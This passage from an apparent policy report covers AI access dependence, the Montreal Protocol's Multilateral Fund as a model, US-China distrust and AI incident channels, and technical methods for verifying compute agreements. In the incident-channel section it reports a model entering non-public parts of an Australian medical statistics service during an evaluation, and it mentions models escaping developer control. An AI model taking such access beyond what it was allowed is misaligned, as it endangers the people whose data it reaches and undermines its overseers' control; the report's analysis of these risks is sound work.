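### Depending on other countries' models

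The American order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 gave other governments, including allies, a new reason to worry about access. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution wrote in the headline of a July article that the embargo "scorches" the Trump administration's "hopes to export American AI".

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", and HM Treasury announced another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The policy predates the Fable 5 order, since Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025, but the order may have strengthened the case for it. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Under the same October package, Britain's new laboratory for AI and biological threats will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI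 and Anthropic, so part of its work will depend on American companies and American export policy.

Dependence can also weaken regulation. Chatham House argues that worry about access has made middle powers less willing to adopt strict rules, and that many poorer countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own AI rules. British ministers, for example, fear losing access to models if they pass an AI law. A government in that position may hesitate to act on its testers' findings, even if the testers are excellent.

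Open-weight models partly solve the access problem. Once a government has downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw them, sensitive data can stay in the country, and testers can study the model's internal workings without asking permission. But they can start only after release, when a dangerous model is already public. Countries could instead pool money to build their own models, and the United Nations panel thinks coalitions may be necessary to do this. That would reduce dependence on the United States and China, though a smaller partner would still depend on the coalition.

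### How the Multilateral Fund works

The best-known attempt to help poorer countries keep an international commitment is the Multilateral Fund, which governments added to the Montreal Protocol in 1990. The protocol requires them to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The fund works as follows:

1. Industrialised countries pay in, broadly according to their share of UN dues, and agree on a new total every three years. For 2024 to 2026 they agreed on $965 million.
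2. A developing country draws up a plan with yearly ceilings on its use of the chemicals. The World Bank or one of three UN agencies usually helps to write the plan and carry it out.
3. A committee of seven developing and seven industrialised countries decides on the grant. It pays the "incremental cost", meaning the extra expense of complying. If a factory needs $2 million of new equipment and would have spent $500,000 on replacements anyway, the extra cost is $1.5 million. The fund also supports a small ozone office in each government and trains customs officers and repair technicians.
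4. The money arrives in instalments. Before releasing the next one, the committee looks at whether the country stayed under its ceiling, often with an independent check of import licences and customs records. It can cut the grant by an amount agreed in advance for each excess tonne.

The strongest evidence for the fund's effect is that China and India joined the protocol after governments had agreed to create the fund. Both had refused to join without financial help, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries then largely ended their use of CFCs by the 2010 deadline, at least ten years after industrialised countries did.

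It is uncertain how much of this the money achieved. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that would have spread to some extent anyway. *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (1996), Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman's study of the fund's early years, called it a "partial success story". At least India and China would probably not have joined without the fund, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect on later compliance from that of the trade rules.

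Changes that outside money paid for can also be reversed. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that global emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported that production had ended. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. China had received money from the fund to stop using CFC-11. Air-monitoring stations detected the new emissions, which China's official records had not shown, and emissions soon fell again.

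### Help with using AI and help with governing it

AI has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body, proposed a global fund and a network for developing skills, and Secretary-General António Guterres has since named a target of $3 billion. In July 2026 the fund was still a proposal.

Governments and companies have promised money for smaller programmes. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain, Canada and other partners announced £80 million for AI for Development, which began in Africa. The American government and eight technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in 2024 and promised over $100 million, although the United States has since cut back foreign aid. Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit, started with $400 million in pledges for AI projects in the public interest.

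| Programme | Money | Main recipients | Result or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | $965 million for 2024–2026 | Nearly 150 developing countries | CFC use largely ended by 2010, measured in tonnes |
| AI for Development | £80 million announced in 2023 | African universities, innovators and governments | Targets of eight laboratories and ten countries with regulatory frameworks |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | Over $100 million promised in 2024 | Researchers and developers in poorer countries | No common measure |
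| Current AI | $400 million pledged in 2025 | Public-interest projects | No common measure |
| Global Fund on AI | $3 billion target | Developing countries | Not yet operating |

The sums are not tiny compared with the ozone fund, but most of the money is for using AI. Such help can produce measurable results. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that the screening worked because clinics already existed to treat those who needed it. This may be a very good use of aid, but a health ministry can run an excellent screening programme without employing anyone who could tell whether a frontier model helps people make a pathogen.

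Wider use of AI may add to the work of governing it, because more hospitals, banks and schools would depend on systems that nobody in the country can inspect. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access is desirable in itself, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They may underrate how much poorer countries could gain, but they are right that access and oversight are separate goods. The dialogue's co-chairs partly agree in their summary, which calls for building "capacity, not access alone" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

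The evidence that outside help improves AI governance is much weaker. AI for Development at least set a target for regulatory frameworks, but a country can adopt a framework that nobody enforces. No independent evaluation appears to have measured whether any of the AI programmes left a government better able to test a model or act on the results. Useful measures would include whether local staff can repeat another institute's test and get the same result, whether they are still in their jobs three years later, and whether a regulator or ministry has changed a decision because of their work.

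Some of this help could be cheap. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so new teams don't have to write their own. Joint exercises can teach staff how to use it. The United Nations panel suggests regional institutes and temporary postings for regulators, which would let several countries share a few specialists. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Costa Rican science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) call for a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to attend negotiations, as one does for the UN's climate science panel. The fund would give these countries a voice in the talks but would not pay for testing.

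A small institute could also find dangers that the large ones miss. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and the panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile payments. A Kenyan team of six would be better placed to test for such dangers than a hundred people in London, and would cost about $2 million a year even at American rates. A donor could pay for the team in instalments, as the Multilateral Fund does, and release each instalment once another institute had repeated a sample of the team's tests.

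AI differs from ozone in which countries need the money. India and China could have become large producers of CFCs, so paying them to comply directly protected the ozone layer. Most countries that want help with AI can't build a frontier model, so their refusal to cooperate would do less damage. Their cooperation still matters, because they can bargain with their markets, data centre sites and UN votes, and because criminals can misuse a model from anywhere. But the United States and China, whose developers build nearly all the leading models, can already afford to test them. Scholars disagree about how often governments break agreements because they can't comply, but a grant would do little to change either country's behaviour.

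## Distrust between rival states

Neither the United States nor China can be sure that the other would keep a promise to slow down. Two governments may each prefer that both hold back and still end up racing, because each has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

### Why restraint can fail when both sides want it

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this problem. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI model until safeguards are ready or race ahead with it. Each pair of numbers below shows how good the result is for A, then for B, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

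| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A holds back, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each country would want to break it even if it were certain the other would keep it.

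In the assurance game, mutual restraint is the best result for both countries, and each races only out of fear that the other will. How much trust a country needs depends on what it would suffer if it held back alone. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B holding back, and treat the numbers in the table as amounts. Holding back is then worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should hold back if *q* is above one half. But if A thinks falling behind would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, *q* has to be above 0.875. Two countries that would rather not race may therefore race because each believes the other's lead would be decisive.

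The political scientist Robert Jervis used the same two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why some arms races are easier to stop than others. Good information about the other side may be enough to stop an arms race in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, states must stand to lose by cheating.

It is unclear whether the United States and China would each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, and their preferences may differ. President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that thinks this way may prefer a race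 it expects to win to any joint slowdown, in which case neither information nor penalties would get it to agree to one. Chinese leaders speak more warmly of restraint, but China has much less computing power and so more to gain from a joint slowdown. Their words are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if they were ahead.

### When cheating stops paying

If two countries do reach an agreement, a simple condition describes when a self-interested government will comply:

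*p* × *L* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that the other side detects cheating, *L* is the cheater's loss if caught, and *g* is the gain from cheating. Suppose that secretly training a banned model is worth 10 to a government, and that it would lose 40 through sanctions and reduced cooperation if caught. Compliance then requires *p* × 40 > 10, so *p* must exceed 0.25. With a 20% chance of detection, the government cheats because it expects to gain 10 and lose only 8, but with a 30% chance it expects to lose 12 and complies.

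Nobody has credible estimates of these values for AI, but the condition still helps show what a proposed measure would change. Inspections raise *p*, and penalties raise *L*. Evidence that a hastily developed model would endanger the country developing it lowers *g*. If *g* fell below zero, which is possible, that country's government would comply even without inspections.

The condition omits several things that matter in practice, including false alarms. If an honest government may also be punished by mistake, with probability *f*, compliance protects it less, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *L* > *g*. If *f* is 10%, *p* in the example must exceed 0.35. A checking system that accuses governments too readily can therefore weaken their reason to comply.

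Timing is also missing. If one country discovers a secret project only after the other has gained a decisive advantage, it may no longer be able to punish anyone, and *L* falls towards zero just when it matters. Punishment also harms the punisher. A government that needs its rival's minerals or markets may overlook a violation, and the rival may count on that.

The gain from cheating may be larger than any penalty. If a government values a decisive lead at 100 and the worst penalty is equivalent to a loss of 40, even certain detection would not stop it. The condition also treats each country as one decision-maker, but companies do most of the training. A government could therefore break an agreement without knowing it, and one that planned to cheat might expect an employee to expose it.

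### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office.

Biden and President Xi Jinping did reach one understanding in Lima that November. They agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither offered the other any way to check this, and an outsider can hardly inspect the software in a nuclear command system, so *p* is close to zero. Both sides may comply anyway, because few leaders would see any gain in letting a machine start a nuclear war. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leadership. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic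 system for ordering retaliation, because it feared such an attack.

Official contact on AI resumed under Trump through an unusual route, a round of trade talks in September 2026. During the talks, the two governments held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first AI dialogue, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the delegations and met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

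Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and on 26 September both governments published the results. According to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency Xinhua, they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

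The two governments used different names for what they had created. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese announcement refers only to AI. The difference may be harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if American officials later read the term narrowly, they could exclude accidents with ordinary AI systems from the channel, and those can also be dangerous.

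One such accident may have happened shortly before. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blog post about the talks, retells a CNN report from 18 September. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the talks. If the account is accurate, an incident channel would not have prevented the mistake, because the Americans did not yet know they had made one. But it could have helped if the boarding had gone ahead and China had taken it for a deliberate provocation.

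The talks continued despite a good deal of hostility. Earlier in September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda. This probably made agreement easier, but it also means the two sides are not discussing the subject on which they most distrust each other.

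### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

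Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but as of early December there appears to be no public record that the promised round of the dialogue took place. Bessent did not mention one when he described the trip's results on television the day after the meeting. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as set for November. Officials may have met privately during the summit, but if so, they have published no results.

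Neither government has named who will staff the incident channel or announced that it is working. Bessent has spoken of swift notice of a "serious incident", but the governments have not published a definition of the term, a deadline for alerts or what the recipient should do. Huxiu suggests that they disagree about who decides whether an incident is serious enough, and that China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

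Chinese officials seem to know what is missing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations and then published a commentary on the November agenda. The commentary, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the two sides agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen when a country fails to report. The last item goes further than anything in the September agreement, but the commentary does not commit the Chinese government.

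A recent case shows why these details matter. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian medical statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Had the service been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for American espionage. It is unclear whether the September agreement would have required American officials to warn them. American officials also could not have warned them until OpenAI had noticed the problem and reported it.

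A rival state may not believe even a prompt warning. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message, claiming that a model had escaped its developer's control. The warning would be more convincing if it included something useful to the recipient or risky for the sender to share, such as the addresses the model was attacking from and a way to block it. But those details could help the recipient study the model, so the sender has a reason to withhold them.

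The Shenzhen summit produced a new pledge on military AI. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Under that wording, an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets counts as involved. States are also more tempted to cheat than they are with nuclear weapons, because a force that lets machines choose targets can react faster than one that waits for people.

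Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their next chance to settle the details.

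### Talking to each other and writing global rules

The United States and China disagree more about global AI rules than about talking to each other. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. China's Foreign Ministry said on 28 September that it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI and is also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

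Each country's position fits its interests. The United States leads in AI and has more to lose from rules that other countries help to write. China can expect support at the UN from many developing countries. A bilateral channel suits both because it limits neither country's models, which also means that joining it requires little trust.

### What hotlines and incident agreements have achieved

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The red telephone was a teleprinter link that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the leaders took so many hours to arrive that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had one read out on the radio.

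The best evidence for the hotline's value comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the American navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders who saw American warplanes heading for the war zone might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. No one can know whether they would have acted on that conclusion, and people tend to remember the crises that ended well.

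Later agreements were more specific. A 1971 accord required each superpower to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how ships and aircraft behaved near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that dangerous encounters became much less common.

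Relations between the superpowers were already improving in 1972, so the agreement does not deserve all the credit. It also did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. But the annual meetings mostly continued when relations worsened, perhaps because naval officers ran them and had crews to protect. In contrast, the American side of the AI dialogue has depended heavily on Bessent, so the dialogue could end when he leaves office.

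The 1972 agreement also worked under favourable conditions. Both crews could see a near-collision, so neither navy could easily deny it. A laboratory can hide an AI incident, and governments tend to hide embarrassing accidents when they can. Soviet officials said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation two days later. This suggests that it is risky to rely on states to send alerts about events that nobody else can detect.

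The American record with China is less encouraging than the record with the Soviet Union. Washington and Beijing set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. American officials tend to see such channels as tools for managing crises, while China has withdrawn contact to show displeasure. An AI channel would be more reliable if the two sides tested it every week, so that an unanswered message would be a visible breach rather than an ordinary diplomatic gesture.

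According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries also lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common idea of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1971 accord had the advantage that both governments knew what a nuclear detonation was.

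### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials can discuss subjects that governments are not ready to negotiate. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This red line is more specific than anything the two governments have jointly said about civilian AI.

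Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that unofficial talks between American and Soviet scientists, including those at the Pugwash conferences, helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed the idea that defensive weapons could be dangerous, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty restricting them. Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, such as the cost of competing with American technology, so it is uncertain how much the scientists influenced the decision.

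Nobody has traced a government decision on AI to one of these dialogues with much confidence. Experts cannot commit their governments, and Chinese participants may be less free to depart from official positions. The dialogues are probably most useful for preparing definitions and draft procedures, such as those the incident channel needs, so that officials can adopt them quickly when leaders want an agreement.

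### Which safety topics rivals can share

Some technical cooperation is possible even between countries that deeply distrust each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether cooperation on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes that research on verification and the development of shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

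A protocol might list whom to call, which machines to disconnect and which records to keep in the first hour after a model escapes its developer's control. It would reveal something about how a laboratory organises its staff but almost nothing about how it trains a model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains expert knowledge about making pathogens. A rival would also learn from the results how capable the model is. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could avoid most of these problems if the two sides shared only methods, such as how long to let a model work on a task or how to check whether it recognises that it is being tested. Each side could then test its own models and keep the questions and scores private.

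Nuclear safety offers a partial precedent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that rivals can share simple safety technologies more easily than complex ones. A rival can copy a simple device from a general description, but sharing a complex one requires long contact between the people who build the weapons, which is what security officials most want to prevent. Much of AI safety may be complex in this way, because a method for controlling a model often depends on how its developer trained it, and a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army.

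The safest topics to share are therefore often the least reassuring. If China gives the United States an excellent emergency checklist, American officials still don't learn whether a Chinese laboratory is secretly training a banned model. The exchange makes accidents less likely but doesn't change *p* in the compliance condition. Rivals can also develop verification tools together without yet opening their own laboratories, and those tools could later raise *p* if the rivals reached an agreement worth checking.

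## Technical ways to verify compliance

No government would let another country read everything on its computers, even though that would be the surest way to check a promise about AI. The computers hold model weights that a rival could steal, companies' trade secrets and sometimes military work. Engineers are therefore developing checks that show whether a state has kept a promise while revealing little else. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed similar systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

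### Two rules and what an inspector must see

Suppose two states agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set size without notifying the other. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. To verify compliance with the agreement, an inspector has to know where all large collections of AI chips are, because a single hidden data centre could be enough to evade the check. The inspector also has to know what those chips have been doing and whether the operators' records are true.

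Suppose the two states also agree to test each new model before releasing it. The inspector then needs evidence that the test took place, that the result was as reported, and that the model people are using is the one the testers examined. This is easier than searching for hidden chips, because it concerns a particular model that the developer has announced.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed technical account of the problem. It divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, confirming that it followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A state that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch cheating 95% of the time on three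 tasks and 20% of the time on the fourth, their overall chance of catching it is therefore about 20%. Checking compliance with the rule on training runs involves all four tasks, while the rule on testing mostly involves the first two.

Many proposals rely on a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single number in the file gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a model's weights on the day of a test without revealing the weights. If it later loads the weights into a machine that both sides trust, the machine can confirm that they have not changed.

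### Counting chips

The simplest proposal is a registry that lists the owner and location of every AI chip. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. The inspectors would learn how many chips a country has and where, but not what the chips are doing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), governments could start such inspections immediately if they granted access.

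One recommendation is to track chips from the factory, because searching for secret data centers is less reliable. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, none of which needs to stand out. But inspectors would have to trace the millions of chips already in use. A chip registry would also have to cover the chips China makes for itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to those in Taiwan that supply Nvidia.

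A chip could instead report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. The other state would learn only the chip's general location and would not need to send inspectors. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to require better-protected chips than those now in use.

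### Watching power and network traffic

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could measure how much electricity the chips use without learning much about a company's models. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that power use also reveals little about how much computing took place. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so it ruled out practically nothing. A schedule designed to deceive the verifier hid work equal to at least 41% of that capacity.

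The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work and the operator had to accept the tightest restrictions. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves room for the work of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips could together do a large training run.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from the H200, a newer chip than the A100 (2020). The sensing hardware came from the engineering firm Amodo Design. Such bench tests are a necessary start, but a data centre has thousands of chips and cooling equipment, and its operator may not want the measurement to succeed.

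*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world that would hash and timestamp everything that passes through. The verifier would keep the hashes but not the traffic, and could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches them. The device is still a design. It would not detect a hidden data centre or show whether the declared work was allowed.

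Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that may suit the training rule better. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, which the slow connection could not carry. It could still carry users' questions and the model's answers, so the data centre could keep selling its services. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cables but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think the method would require only minor changes to existing technology.

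### Rerunning part of the work

A verifier can check a training record by repeating some of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model. It gives the verifier hashes of the snapshots, the training data and the code.
2. The verifier later picks some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
3. The developer loads the earlier snapshot of each pair, with the data and code, into a small group of computers that both sides have secured.
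4. Those computers repeat the training between the two snapshots and compare the result with the later one.
5. The verifier learns only whether they match.

Even when a developer is honest, the results may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a similar check for a company's customers, accepts small differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims for exact matches when a finished model answers questions. A dishonest developer might also create a false record that passes the check. Baker and colleagues list many defences against this, but researchers have tested few of them, and a new form of deception could get past them.

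Alternatively, the developer can use cryptography to prove mathematically that it did the computation correctly, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat anything. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the resources needed for running models, a light form of fine-tuning and small-scale training, all far smaller jobs than frontier training. It found that memory limits which jobs are feasible.

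### How many checks are enough

Repeating all the work would cost about as much as doing it the first time, so verifiers would check a sample. Suppose that 1% of the computing hours at a country's known data centres went to undeclared work. A randomly chosen hour is then innocent with probability 0.99, and *n* randomly chosen hours are all innocent with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one undeclared hour is therefore

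*P* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a country's data-centre hours violate the agreement, a verifier has to check 299 randomly chosen hours for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, and 459 for a 99% chance. These sample sizes barely change whether the data centres ran for a million hours or a billion, which makes sampling attractive for a large industry.

In a year, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. If they run at about 40% of their maximum speed, 1% of that time is enough for roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

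The calculation assumes that the verifier has a complete list of hours, chooses from it at random and always recognises undeclared work. If the verifier fails to recognise half of the undeclared hours it checks, it needs 598 checks for the same 95% chance of detection. Sampling also can't detect undeclared work on chips missing from the list.

Inspectors can miss undeclared work if they sample sites instead of hours. Suppose a country has 100 data centres of equal size and does all its undeclared work in one. Inspectors who visit three centres and check 100 hours in each make 300 checks, but have only a 3% chance of visiting the right one. They would need records from all 100 centres.

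False alarms are another problem. If each check wrongly flags an innocent hour 1% of the time, 299 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 95% of honest countries. Honest countries would then be flagged almost as often as cheating ones, so *p* and *f* would almost cancel out in the compliance condition and honesty would bring little benefit. The verifier would have to follow a first alarm with a more thorough check before accusing a country.

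### Chips that record their own work

A chip could also keep the record itself. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key inside the chip. The verifier would receive a certificate that a specific model was trained with specific code and data, without seeing any of them.

Baker and colleagues think this method could give the most precise results, but they say today's chips are probably not secure enough for it. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of large companies' chips. Intel reported that 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology came to light in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China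 would also have to trust records from American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust records from Huawei's chips.

A separate device attached to existing chips could avoid some of these problems. It can be simple, and both sides can take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware.

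### Testing a secret model with secret questions

The rule on testing before release is hard to verify mainly because both sides need to keep secrets. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, and the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions, since the developer could train the model to pass them. Confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips, is meant to solve this. Each side encrypts its material so that only a program both have approved can use it. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail". If the developer later shows that the model it is offering to the public has the same hash as the tested model, the inspector knows that the testers examined the right one.

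Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. No other technical method has come as close to real use, though all three participants wanted the pilot to succeed. A hostile state with physical control of the chips would be much harder to guard against. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither could see the other's data.

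Ordinary outside audits, like those leading developers have promised the White House, are easier to arrange. They may satisfy the American government, but Beijing would be unlikely to trust an auditor that an American developer chose and paid.

Even a perfectly secure test applies only to the version tested. Developers update their models often, and each update changes the hash, so the agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test.

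### Employees and spies

Governments could immediately start using employees as sources of information about compliance. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, and protect and perhaps pay those who report violations. Inspectors could also interview employees and compare their accounts. Inspectors would learn about particular violations, and limits on their questions could protect trade secrets.

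OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them closely. With only 20 people in the project, the chance falls to 18%, even at 1% each. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people, and whistleblowing will become a less reliable way to detect it.

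Intelligence agencies can look for violations without another state's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages and informants. A large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide completely. But a government may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source, and intelligence can be wrong. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors never found them.

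### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

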